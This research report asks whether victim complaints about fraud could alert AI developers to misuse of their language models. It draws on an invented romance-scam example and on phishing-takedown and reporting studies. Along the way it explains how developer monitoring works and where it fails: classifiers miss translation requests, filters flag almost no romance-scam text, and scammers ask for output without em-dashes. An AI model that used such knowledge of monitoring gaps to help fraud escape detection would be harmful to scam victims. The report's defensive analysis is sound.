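# Turning victim reports into misuse signals for AI developers

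## What a developer sees of misuse, and what only victims see

People use large language models, which are AI systems that write and translate text, to commit fraud. The companies that develop them, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid this and close the accounts of customers they catch. They detect fraud mostly from what passes through their own systems. The person who receives a fraudulent message is usually not a customer of the developer and often doesn't know that a model was involved. If they complain, it is to a bank, a phone network, a dating site or the police.

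Such a complaint is a victim report, meaning a person's or organisation's account of harm or attempted harm against them. The places that receive these reports are called downstream reporting channels. One of the largest is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That year the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording 22,364 with losses of nearly $893m, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. An AI developer learns nothing merely from a complaint being filed with the FBI. Whether reports like these could expose misuse that developers now miss depends first on who holds which evidence.

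### A romance scam from prompt to bank transfer

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into a "ping" (making first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (demanding money). In an invented example of this real method, a worker in a scam compound targets Paul, a retired surveyor.

The worker asks a chatbot to write a dating profile for a widowed architect called Clara and a friendly opening message in English. The developer has the prompt, the output, the time of the request, and some account details, such as an email address, perhaps a payment card, and a network address that probably belongs to a VPN, a service that hides the user's location. Paul has Clara's profile and her message. The dating site has a record of how the profile was registered and who else Clara wrote to.

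They chat for six weeks, by now on an encrypted messaging app. Sometimes the worker asks the chatbot to make a clumsy draft warmer, and sometimes pastes in Paul's last few messages and asks for a reply. So the developer has some of Paul's words, but doesn't know who he is or that he believes Clara is real. Paul has the whole conversation, including the messages the worker wrote without the chatbot.

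Then a senior colleague takes over and sends Paul a link to a trading site, where his first deposit appears to grow. He transfers £18,000. His bank has a record of the payment and of the account that received it. Paul has the site's address, and he learns that he has been robbed when he tries to withdraw the money. The developer may have nothing from this stage.

Most of these details come from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 145 scam-compound insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. The insiders routinely used it to polish drafts, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. They also agreed that senior staff handle the last stage, because a mistake there can waste weeks of grooming. Most of the 145 were trafficking survivors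 whom the researchers reached through charities and field contacts, so the sample cannot show how common ChatGPT is across the trade, but it gives a good picture of what a worker types into it.

Some offenders tell the developer far more than Paul's do. An operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait" aimed a fake dating service at young Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take at the end. OpenAI judged from such inputs that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but said that these inputs were its main evidence and that it could not verify them. Scam workers have reasons to exaggerate to their supervisors. The victims could have reported how much they actually paid.

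### How developers look for misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which covers cases from March of that year, names the main methods of detecting misuse. Programs called classifiers check a user's request, or the model's answer, for signs of harm. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns. Human investigators then follow up what looks suspicious.

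Clio is the best documented of the summarising tools (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to group the notes into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster based on samples from it, and analysts browse the clusters as a map. For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations and removes any summary that contains private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety work, where a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts.

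Grouping similar conversations can expose abuse that no single conversation would. In one case, Clio grouped requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the classifiers. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared the ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged conversations in each cluster. The two broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Although such material is different from fraud, the weakness matters here because translation is one of the three things scam workers most often want.

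Anthropic's March 2025 cases show how much a developer can learn from these methods. The company banned a customer running more than a hundred political bot accounts on social media, another collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, a novice building malware, and a group posing as hiring managers to defraud job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The recruitment scammers pasted in poorly written English and asked Claude to make it read like a native speaker's. Anthropic knew that the political bots had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but it had not confirmed any successful deployment in the other three cases.

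The applicants were the people who could have confirmed the recruitment fraud. *Incident 1054* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists job seekers in Eastern Europe among those allegedly harmed. Its five sources are Anthropic's own post and four articles about that post, and none comes from a job seeker.

### Why the gaps remain

Nearly all requests to translate a love letter are innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be harmless or abusive depending on context, so the company looks for patterns of behaviour over time. The context that would show whether a request is abusive is often on the recipient's phone, where the developer can't see it.

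Gressel and colleagues tested how content filters handle this. They had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering the friendly stages of a romance scam, and human experts checked some of them. They then ran every message through Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective, which are all available to outside developers. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two no more than 2%. All of these flags were mistakes. For example, a message teasing the other person about their awkwardness was flagged as harassment. Llama Guard caught 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency. The test does not measure the detection that OpenAI or Anthropic run internally, where staff can also look at accounts and their history, but it does show that the text itself contains little to detect.

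Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger case. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the deception and the charging were "not visible from inside any exchange". Other companies' models drafted replies for paid human workers and made the pictures, so no developer's records covered the whole operation. Anthropic still uncovered it. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which probably left more evidence than the chats did. A worker who uses a model only to polish messages leaves no evidence of that kind.

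Clio's makers acknowledge related limits. Clio cannot determine what a user intends, and it covers conversations but not their consequences. It needs a pattern across many conversations, so it is of little use for a rare but serious case. It also excludes conversations that Anthropic keeps no record of under agreements with some customers. No developer can see what offenders do with a model they run on their own computers.

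### Five steps from report to signal

A developer needs misuse signals from outside, meaning information specific enough to open an inquiry, act on an account or improve a detector. Paul's complaint is not yet a misuse signal. Someone has to make the report, it has to reach an organisation that can act on it, that organisation has to sort it from everything else it receives, someone has to attribute the material to a model and an account, and the developer has to act in response.

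Many victims never report fraud, which is why AARP, the American organisation for older people, considers the FBI's fraud figures only a fraction of the true toll. Offenders also try to prevent reports. In another operation that OpenAI described in 2026, scammers posed as lawyers who recover stolen money and used ChatGPT to produce bogus confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. They also had a copy of the IC3 website, where victims who clicked on "file a complaint" landed in a Telegram chat with an impostor.

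A report that gets past this must still reach someone who can act on it. Paul's bank may be able to stop a payment, but it cannot close a ChatGPT account. Companies do sometimes share information. For example, a lead from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

The obvious way to sort complaints, picking out those that mention AI, can miss cases because victims are poorly placed to know whether it was used. Such complaints made up about 2.2% of the FBI's total in 2025, and the bureau thinks the number may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one of whom was a chatbot posing as a person. A few grew suspicious, but nearly all of them dismissed their suspicions. Once the researchers revealed that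 one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it. Paul would have had even fewer clues, because a person read and sent every message he received.

Attribution means linking the reported material first to a model or developer, and then to the session and account that produced it. Paul can hand over Clara's messages, but nothing in them identifies the model. A developer that still has its session logs, the stored record of inputs and outputs, could in principle search them for the same words. A report can be useful without attribution, because a well-described scam may help improve a detector, but the developer can't close the worker's account without knowing which account it is.

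The final step is action, such as a ban, a new detector or a warning to other companies, but its effect may not last. In May 2026, Anthropic banned one platform that was reselling access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

Three measures help compare channels across these steps. One is speed, the time from the harm or the attempt to the action. Each step adds to that time. Paul's report comes more than six weeks after the first prompt, and the worker may have changed accounts by then. Malware can surface much faster. In a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

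Coverage is the share of all malicious items that a channel learns of or acts on. Each step loses some reports, and the losses compound. Suppose that 20% of victims report, half of the reports reach someone who can pass them on, half of those survive sorting, and a developer can attribute a tenth of the rest to an account. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, so one victim in 200 produces an attributed report. But offenders rarely stop at one victim. If a campaign (a set of messages, sites or accounts run by the same offender) has 200 victims and each has an independent 0.5% chance of producing an attributed report, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A channel can therefore detect most large campaigns even if it misses nearly every message.

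That sum assumes independence, which bias can undermine. Bias is a systematic difference between the cases that get through and those that do not. The victims of one campaign tend to resemble each other, because the offender chose them that way. If they all speak a language that the channel does not handle, or are all too ashamed to complain, 200 victims are hardly more likely than one to produce a report. The young men whom "Date Bait" targeted in Indonesia would hardly show up in an American complaint system. Sorting adds another bias, towards fakes that people recognise as AI and away from polished text.

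### How far phishing is a guide

There is little direct evidence on what happens to victim reports sent to AI developers. The closest large body of evidence is about phishing, in which messages and websites imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. Phishing and similar impersonation were among the complaints the FBI received most often in 2025. Ordinary people make the reports, most of them without technical knowledge, and organisations have to sort large numbers of them quickly. Researchers can also time the outcome, because they can check whether a malicious site is blocked at a given moment. There is good reason to expect AI misuse to be similar in whether people report it, how long it takes and which reports go missing.

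The similarity ends at attribution, because nobody needs to know who built a phishing page, or with what tools, to act against it. A phishing report usually contains a web address, which is both the evidence and the thing to act on. An analyst can open it, confirm that the page imitates a bank, and add the address to a blocklist that browsers and mail filters use to warn or block users. The host can take the site down. If Paul had reported the fake trading site, it could have been blocked and taken down without anyone learning that a chatbot had helped write Clara's letters.

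Those letters contain no equivalent of the address. The worker may have edited them or mixed in text from a second model, and stylistic hints are unreliable. OpenAI found one scam network that asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers had come to treat as a sign of AI writing. Mistakes also have different consequences. When a website is wrongly blocked, the block is public, so the owner can notice and contest it. But if a developer links Paul's messages to the wrong session, its staff may read an unrelated customer's private conversations, and that customer may never find out.

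## Phishing sites: how fast and how often a report leads to a block

If Paul had reported the fake trading site, his report could have reached several organisations, each with different powers to act on it.

### What happens to a reported address

*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) described a reporting route that is still broadly in use. People forward a suspicious email to the bank or company it imitates, or to a collator, an organisation that gathers reports of phishing sites from many sources. One collator, PhishTank, relies on volunteers to check each site. Another, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), is an association of banks, internet providers, security firms and law enforcement agencies.

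Blocklist operators can usually act first. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing blocklist, and Edge uses Microsoft's SmartScreen. Once an operator confirms that a page is fake, it can list the address without anyone's permission, though the site stays online.

Taking down a phishing site requires help from a company that keeps it online. The hosting provider can delete the page or disconnect the server. The registrar that sold the domain name, or the registry that runs its top-level domain (such as .com), can suspend the name so that the address no longer works.

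Who should act on a report depends on how the attacker got the site, as Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *INFERMAL*, a study coordinated by ICANN, the body that oversees domain names. If the attacker registered the domain for phishing, the registrar can suspend it without harming anyone else. But if the attacker broke into a florist's website and added a fake bank page, suspending the domain would take the florist offline too, so the host or the florist has to remove the page. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, classed about two-thirds of some 690,000 phishing domains as registered by attackers and the rest as hijacked.

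Moore and Clayton saw some hosts and registrars remove phishing sites immediately and others act slowly, depending on the company, the country, and even the language skills of whoever made the request. New ICANN contract terms have required more action against abuse since April 2024, but ICANN has no such contracts for country endings such as .cn.

### How long phishing sites survive

For eight weeks in early 2007, Moore and Clayton took confirmed phishing sites from PhishTank and tried to load each one twice an hour until it disappeared. The 1,695 ordinary sites in their sample had a median lifetime of 20 hours, but a minority lasted much longer and raised the average to 62 hours. The longest-lived site stayed up for more than seventeen weeks.

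The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median lifetime is e^μ and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. Moore and Clayton estimated μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47 for lifetimes in hours, which gives a median of about 20 hours and a mean of about 60.

They suggested that this shape arises because a removal depends on several separate conditions: someone has to notice the site, the host has to be used to such requests, and the bank may need a working relationship with the police in the right country. When several of these conditions aren't met, a site can last for weeks.

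The median is roughly what a person who reports a site can expect, but the mean matters more for total harm because sites that stay up keep collecting victims. Moore and Clayton estimated that a typical site collected real details from about 18 people if it lasted one day, and from 8 more on each further day. At that rate, a site that lasted seventeen weeks would have more than 900 victims.

Some of the long lifetimes came from poor coordination. One gang spread its fake bank sites over a pool of domain names and a pool of hacked machines, so removing one machine just sent visitors to another. Its domains lasted 95 hours on average. Registrars removed the names and internet providers removed the machines, but the daily numbers of names and machines removed were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the registrars and providers were barely working together.

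Nearly two decades later, *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger study, which checked 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG's feed every half hour over five months. The median lifetime after an address appeared in the feed was 5.5 hours, but the mean was 54 hours. The typical site now seems to disappear faster, while the long tail has hardly shrunk. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different feeds, and Moore and Clayton left out sites that were already gone when they first looked.

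Neither study can show that reports caused the sites to disappear, because offenders also abandon sites when they have finished with them. Fake US Postal Service sites had a median lifetime of 1.8 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for fake Facebook sites, and Lee and colleagues think the parcel scammers may simply work faster.

### Test sites with a known reporting time

Watching real sites also doesn't show why a site never appears on a blocklist. The operator may have examined it and failed to recognise it as phishing, or may never have heard of it. To distinguish the two, researchers at Arizona State University and PayPal built harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with the company's permission, and reported the copies themselves.

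*PhishFarm*, the first large test by Oest, Safaei and colleagues, put up 2,380 sites and reported groups of them to ten anti-phishing organisations. The full test ran in mid-2018. Many of the sites hid the fake page from some visitors, as real phishing sites do to escape automated checks. Simple hiding techniques reduced the likelihood of blocklisting by more than 55% on average. The researchers also found that warnings were not working properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Because they reported each group to only one organisation, they could not clearly tell whether a blocklist's operator had failed to recognise a site or had never been told about it.

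The follow-up, *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020), solved this by reporting most sites through several routes at once. The researchers launched 2,862 sites in six rounds over nine months. They submitted most of the addresses directly to Google and the APWG, and emailed them to four other organisations. They then checked desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week, measuring time from the report.

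Safe Browsing covered 92.9% of the sites that made no attempt to hide, and typically took 56 minutes to do so. SmartScreen covered 93.2% and took about 2 hours 48 minutes. These results are close to the best that could be expected, because the researchers sent correct addresses immediately and Google had given them a reporting channel that was not yet public. Even so, mobile Chrome and Safari warned about only 57.8% of the same sites. Some of the more elaborate hiding techniques evaded Safe Browsing completely.

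Safe Browsing's coverage depended heavily on who received the report. When the researchers told only the APWG, Safe Browsing eventually listed 98.1% of the sites. When they told only PayPal, the company the pages imitated and the obvious place for a customer to complain, Safe Browsing listed 16.2%. Part of that difference was due to a fault in PayPal's system, which stopped visiting most of the reported sites in the third round. In that round, Safe Browsing's coverage of plain sites fell to 64.8%, even though Google and the APWG had received their own reports. The researchers believe the fault was a key cause of the fall. PayPal fixed it after they pointed it out.

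The contents of a report also mattered. In the last round, the researchers used sites that showed the fake page only to visitors in the United States. They reported half of the sites through Google's ordinary form, which takes only a web address, and the other half through a browser extension that also sends a screenshot, the page's source code and the chain of links leading to it. Safe Browsing listed 20.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second. Google's programs loaded half of the sites in the first group, so failure to reach the page explains only part of that group's low rate.

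The median time to a listing was over ten hours for reports with the extra evidence, against 38 minutes for bare addresses. This comparison is misleading because the bare reports caught only the easy sites. By the fifth hour, the reports with evidence had led to as many listings as the bare reports. The test ran only once, with 54 sites in each group, but the difference in coverage is too large to be chance. A victim who can provide the whole message and a screenshot is probably as useful as several who can only say that a site is fake.

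Takedown was much slower than blocking. Over the same period, one large commercial takedown company took a median of 23.6 hours to take down real PayPal phishing sites.

Blocklists also catch real phishing sites much less often than test sites. Lee and colleagues found only 18.4% of their addresses on Safe Browsing's list, after 4.5 days on average, and 84% of the sites had gone offline by the time Google detected them. All of their addresses came from the APWG, so this result is hard to reconcile with the 98.1% that *PhishTime* measured for reports sent only to the APWG. Lee and colleagues concluded that Google did not have access to the feed, so the sharing arrangements may have changed since 2019. They also checked addresses against a copy of Google's list, which could miss some sites that a browser would block, whereas *PhishTime* checked what browsers displayed. Even so, the lower figure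 is probably a better guide to what happens to a real site that nobody reports to Google directly.

### When the victims arrive

An hour from report to warning is fast, but that figure doesn't measure how many people visited the site before the report. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts these visitors using the logs of the company being imitated. Many phishing pages load logos or other files from the real company's servers, or send the victim to the real website afterwards, so the company's logs record the visit and often show which customer made it. The researchers analysed one large financial company's records from October 2018 to September 2019, covering 404,628 phishing addresses. They estimated that the method could detect about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company.

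The study timed attacks by the visits of people whose accounts an attacker later entered or stole from. On average, the first of these victims visited 8 hours 44 minutes before the site appeared in a phishing feed, and the last visited 12 hours 26 minutes after. The average attack therefore lasted about 21 hours, and about 63% of the victims had visited by the time anti-phishing organisations detected the site.

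Detection reduced the success of the attacks in browsers with built-in warnings. An hour after detection, success had fallen to 71.5% of its pre-detection level, and after two hours to 43.6%. From about the seventh hour, it stayed below 10%.

In a month of emails that customers forwarded to the company, the first report of a phishing campaign arrived on average 9.6 hours after the campaign's first message, about when the feeds were detecting the sites anyway. The researchers concluded that user reports should be only a secondary way of discovering new attacks.

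That conclusion fits the average attack better than the most harmful ones. The largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of identifiable victim visits, and one campaign lasted 259 days. When the researchers reported some of these large sites by hand, the attackers had often moved the page to a new address by the time a blocklist listed the old one. A victim report nine hours into such a campaign would be very early, provided the recipient could use it to find the campaign's other addresses. The data come from a single company, and the results could be quite different for a brand whose customers take longer to notice fraud.

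### When the clock starts

These studies give blocking times of an hour, half a day or several weeks, mostly because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues followed phishing domains over 39 months and measured detection time from registration. For domains that attackers had registered themselves, the median time until a blocklist or feed detected them was 16.3 days. The domains then stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average.

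The timeline below combines their figures with those from *PhishTime* and *Sunrise to Sunset*, rounded, in one invented attack.

| Event | Date and time | Distance from the browser warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker registers the domain | 1 March, 09:00 | 16 days 10 hours before |
| First victim visits the site | 17 March, 09:00 | 10 hours before |
| First victim report arrives | 17 March, 18:00 | 1 hour before |
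| Browsers begin to show a warning | 17 March, 19:00 | |
| Last victim visits the site | 18 March, 06:00 | 11 hours after |
| Registrar removes the domain | 29 March, 07:00 | 11 days 12 hours after |

The same warning comes sixteen days after the domain is registered, ten hours after the first victim visits and one hour after the report. The time from registration shows what registrars might prevent by screening their customers, but it is a poor measure of harm because the domain may have stood empty for most of that period. The time from the first victim measures how well the whole system discovers attacks. The time from the report measures only how quickly the operator handles what it receives, so an operator could do very well on this measure even if most victims had visited the site before it acted.

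The result also depends on which event ends the measurement. A phishing page can disappear within hours while its domain name stays registered for weeks, so Lim and colleagues' 11.5 days do not contradict the 54 hours that Lee and colleagues found.

### What a report at hour nine could still prevent

The share of victims that a report can protect depends on when they visit the site during the attack. Suppose first that their visits are spread evenly over 21 hours. If a report arrives at hour nine and the warning follows an hour later, 11 of the 21 hours remain, so the warning could protect 52% of the victims.

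But visits were not spread evenly. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, only about 37% of victims visited after detection at 8 hours 44 minutes. If those visits are spread evenly over the remaining 12 hours 26 minutes, about a tenth of them happen before the warning appears at hour ten, so the warning could protect about 33% of all victims (0.37 × 0.9). On the same assumptions, and with visits before detection also spread evenly, a report at hour two could protect about 78% of victims, and a report at hour fifteen about 16%.

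A third is only a rough estimate. Some people use browsers without the warning, and the warning takes time to reach the others, which makes the true share smaller. But the late victims in the data got through despite filters and warnings that were already working. Without any block, there would have been more late victims to protect.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else has detected the site. If a feed detected it at 8 hours 44 minutes, a report at hour nine prevents very little. Victim reports are therefore most valuable for attacks that automated systems miss, and the average time of the first report is weak evidence about those attacks.

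Securing the accounts of people who visited the page can also help. About 7.4% of the customers whom the company could identify as visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after the visit, so a company that learns of the site on the second day can often still protect them. The researchers gave the company data on tens of thousands of visits so that it could secure the accounts, and the company adopted the method permanently.

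Speed matters largely because phishing attacks are short. Nine hours is over 40% of a 21-hour attack but less than 1% of the six weeks that Clara and Paul spent chatting. A report in the second week of a romance scam could still arrive before the victim has sent any money.

### Do reports make the difference?

A phishing site that goes offline after a report might have gone offline anyway. Early evidence that notification speeds up removal came from a comparison of takedown companies, which banks hire to remove fake sites and which did not share everything they knew with each other. According to CircleID's *$300 Million Annual Loss Due to Non-Cooperation in Fight Against Phishing* (2008), sites survived about five days longer when the company responsible did not know of them, and about two days longer when it learned of them some time after somebody else had detected them. The sites a company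 misses may also be harder to remove, but that probably doesn't explain all five days.

In the *INFERMAL* study, Nosyk and colleagues monitored phishing domains that had appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. They reported some of these to the registrar through NetBeacon, a reporting service, and measured the time from blocklisting until the registrar or registry disabled each domain. On average, the reported domains stayed up about as long as the others.

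Reports may still be useful despite this result. Every domain in the study was already on a blocklist, and a registrar that follows the same lists would have learned little from another notice. The researchers also kept only domains that somebody disabled within a month, to be sure that attackers had registered them. This suited their main question, why attackers prefer some registrars, but it excluded the cases where a report could have made the most difference, those in which the registrar would otherwise have done nothing. The result is compatible with the one from 2008 if a report matters mainly when it gives the recipient new information.

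The most recent test involved sites that were mostly new to the blocklists. In October 2026, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (*ReDence*, 2026) used an AI system to examine websites on newly certified domains and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. At that point, Safe Browsing had listed 16.3% of them, and 17.7% were unavailable. The researchers reported all of them at once to four protection services and to their hosting companies. Seven days later, Safe Browsing had listed 33.0%, and 41.3% were unavailable.

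The researchers acknowledge that the rise cannot be credited to the reports alone, because there was no unreported control group. They reported everything immediately to protect users, and holding back half of the reports for a week would have been hard to defend. A fairer test might send all the reports immediately but randomly vary how much evidence each contains, or use harmless sites, as *PhishTime* did.

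The replies show the minimum effect of the reports. Hosting companies confirmed that the reports contributed to 583 takedowns, though 27 of the 71 companies never replied. The number of unavailable sites rose by about 950 over the week, so the reports probably contributed to more than half of the new takedowns. Google confirmed a contribution for only 83 sites, while the number of sites it blocked rose by about 675. It may have found most of the others itself, or it may not have said when a report helped.

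These were also much better reports than most victims could write. Each documented what the system had done on the site, what it found there and why that pointed to a scam. Some of the hosts said the detail saved them time and showed them things they had missed.

Even with this help, the outcome depended heavily on the type of scam. Listing and removal rates were highest for sites that imitated banks and card companies. After a week, Safe Browsing had listed 69.8% of them and 80.5% were unavailable. For fake investment sites, like the one that took Paul's £18,000, the figures were 29.0% and 37.6%. A copy of a bank's login page is easy to recognise as a fake because there is a real one to compare it with. A trading platform that exists only to take deposits may look like any other small financial company until a victim tries to withdraw money and finds evidence of fraud that a program can't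 get from checking the page.

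## Who reports phishing, who does not, and what the reporter hears back

Only victims can supply that evidence, and most of them never send it to anyone who could act on it, partly because reporting is harder than it looks. *From Victims to Defenders* (Sun, Kokulu and colleagues, 2024) examined the process in the United States, from the search for a place to report phishing through to the reply.

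### Finding somewhere to report

The researchers first collected the advice a person would likely find. They asked people what they would type into a search engine after receiving a phishing message, and built 1,209 searches from the 147 usable responses. The searches covered phishing by email, text and phone, and the 100 largest American companies. Most respondents said they would give up within 20 results, so the researchers looked at the top 20 on Google for each search and found 575 relevant official pages.

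Only 65 of the 100 companies offered advice on reporting, and 44 had a dedicated channel. Forty-three accepted reports of phishing emails, but only 14 accepted reports of phishing texts and 12 of phishing calls. The advice was often contradictory. One government agency wanted victims to file a complaint with the FBI's IC3, while another wanted everyone who received a phishing email to do so. One company told people to delete phishing emails and not report them. In 2022, many pages still recommended an email address that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had retired in 2019.

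Sun and colleagues then gave 89 people an invented phishing attack and asked them to find out where to report it. Fifteen chose not to report, and 62 of the other 74 found a channel. Real reporting rates are probably much lower, because the researchers paid the participants and told them the message was phishing. Only 42% had reported a phishing attack before.

Those who declined mostly said that reporting took too much effort or would achieve nothing, but only about a dozen people gave reasons. More people explained why they would not report to the company that the attacker was imitating. Nearly half of the participants would not do so, and 53% of these doubted that it would do any good. About a fifth saw the company as another victim and thought they shouldn't report to it.

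### What happened to 646 test reports

To find out whether this pessimism was justified, the researchers put up harmless fake company pages, each on its own domain. They reported 518 URLs to 37 companies by email and 28 to two others through web forms. They also forwarded 100 text messages to 7726, a number for reporting suspicious texts, and checked Google's Safe Browsing blocklist every five minutes. Nobody else knew the URLs, so a visit to a page meant that a person or program had followed up on the report.

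| Route | Sites reported | Share blocked | Median time to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the imitated company | 518 | 3.3% | 7.9 hours |
| Company web form | 28 | 0% | |
| Text forwarded to 7726 | 100 | 73.0% | 3.6 hours |

Safe Browsing blocked 13.9% of the sites, but that average mostly reflects how many reports the researchers sent by each route. Reports to 7726 accounted for 73 of the 90 blocked sites. Nobody visited 28.5% of the sites. All of these had been reported to companies, which did not visit about a third of the sites reported to them. Ten companies visited none.

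The companies may have done slightly better than the table shows. Some contacted the hosting provider or registrar, which had agreed to leave the sites up for the experiment. But the researchers received such complaints about only 12 sites, and counting all 12 as additional successes would bring the overall rate to just 16%. Some companies may also wait for several reports of the same site before acting. The 7726 result comes from a single phone network, and others may perform differently.

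Some reports were hard to deliver. Two companies asked people to forward phishing emails, but their filters rejected the forwarded messages as dangerous. The researchers had to disguise the web addresses to get the messages through. They also phoned two companies, whose staff told them to delete the message and never took the address.

Of the 37 companies that received emails, 19 replied, mostly with automatic messages. Four confirmed that a message was phishing, but none said whether anyone had blocked the site. One company apologised for the reporter's trouble logging in. The 7726 service, the most effective route, sent only an automatic text asking for the sender's number. This gave reporters no more sign of success than the routes that achieved almost nothing, so people cannot tell from the replies which route is worth using.

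### A report button at work

Reporting works much better inside a large company. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a firm of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the firm sent each of 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails at random times. Employees could report anything suspicious with a button in their email program.

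About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the first customer report took hours to arrive on average. Lain and colleagues estimated that a campaign against 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, and that at least one would very probably arrive within five minutes.

Employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%, which suggests about nine reports from 100 people. If employees act independently and each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one of the nine does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If each has at least a 30% chance of arriving within half an hour, the chance that at least one does is at least 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. So a company can detect a campaign quickly even if nine out of ten employees never report it.

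Lain and colleagues put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, but this figure must include the simulated emails, because only about 18% of the 7,191 other emails employees reported were malicious. Of the rest, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters.

The firm could handle so many false alarms because software checked the reports first. Over the 15 months, staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overruled the software in 50 of them. In the last five months, the system received 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the firm linked these reports to 252 large campaigns with a total of 28,830 emails. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study.

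The button removed most of the obstacles that Sun and colleagues had met. Employees didn't have to find a reporting channel or decide which organisation was responsible. Their reports went to a team that already had access to the firm's email and could search other inboxes for the same attack. Members of the public have to find a channel themselves, and the organisation they choose may have neither the original message nor the power to act.

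Reporting is even harder for victims of AI misuse. An AI developer cannot add a report button to the dating site or messaging app where Paul read Clara's messages. Some developers have public report forms, but Paul would first have to suspect that Clara used AI and then guess which developer's AI it was.

### What might bring in more reports

Sun and colleagues recommended sending people automatic feedback when their report arrives, when someone finds that the site is malicious, and when the site is blocked. They also suggested that one government body, such as the FTC, take responsibility for all phishing reports. The ReportScams.gov Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create a central portal that forwards reports to the right authority and tells people where their reports went, according to *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who deliberately engage scammers.

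Some evidence suggests that feedback encourages reporting. In a study by Lain and colleagues, half of the employees heard the result of every report, and the other half heard back only when they had reported a harmless email. Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email reported more emails overall.

But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers counted people as having received positive feedback only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email. The comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails, even if they had been assigned to full feedback. Someone who reports many emails is more likely to get at least one right, so the positive-feedback group would probably have reported more emails even if feedback had no effect.

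Making a form easier to complete has clearer benefits. In October 2020, the FTC reduced its online complaint process from seven steps to two and let people start by describing what had happened. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared complaints just before and after the change. Completed online complaints rose by 28%, although no more people visited the site. People were also more likely to give their age, their location and the name of the company involved.

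The FTC changed its message at the same time. One of the first screens on the old site warned that the agency could not resolve individual complaints, which made many users feel that complaining was a waste of time. The new site emphasised that reports help protect the community. The study cannot separate the effect of this message from that of the shorter form. Still, the users' reaction suggests a drawback to one of Sun and colleagues' recommendations, that agencies state prominently whether they resolve individual cases. Victims deserve such a notice, but it should probably also explain what a report can achieve.

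### How many victims report, and to whom

Even a 28% increase leaves most fraud unreported. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed three FTC surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty percent had complained to the seller or manufacturer, about 12% to a bank or other payment company, and only 4.8% to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies.

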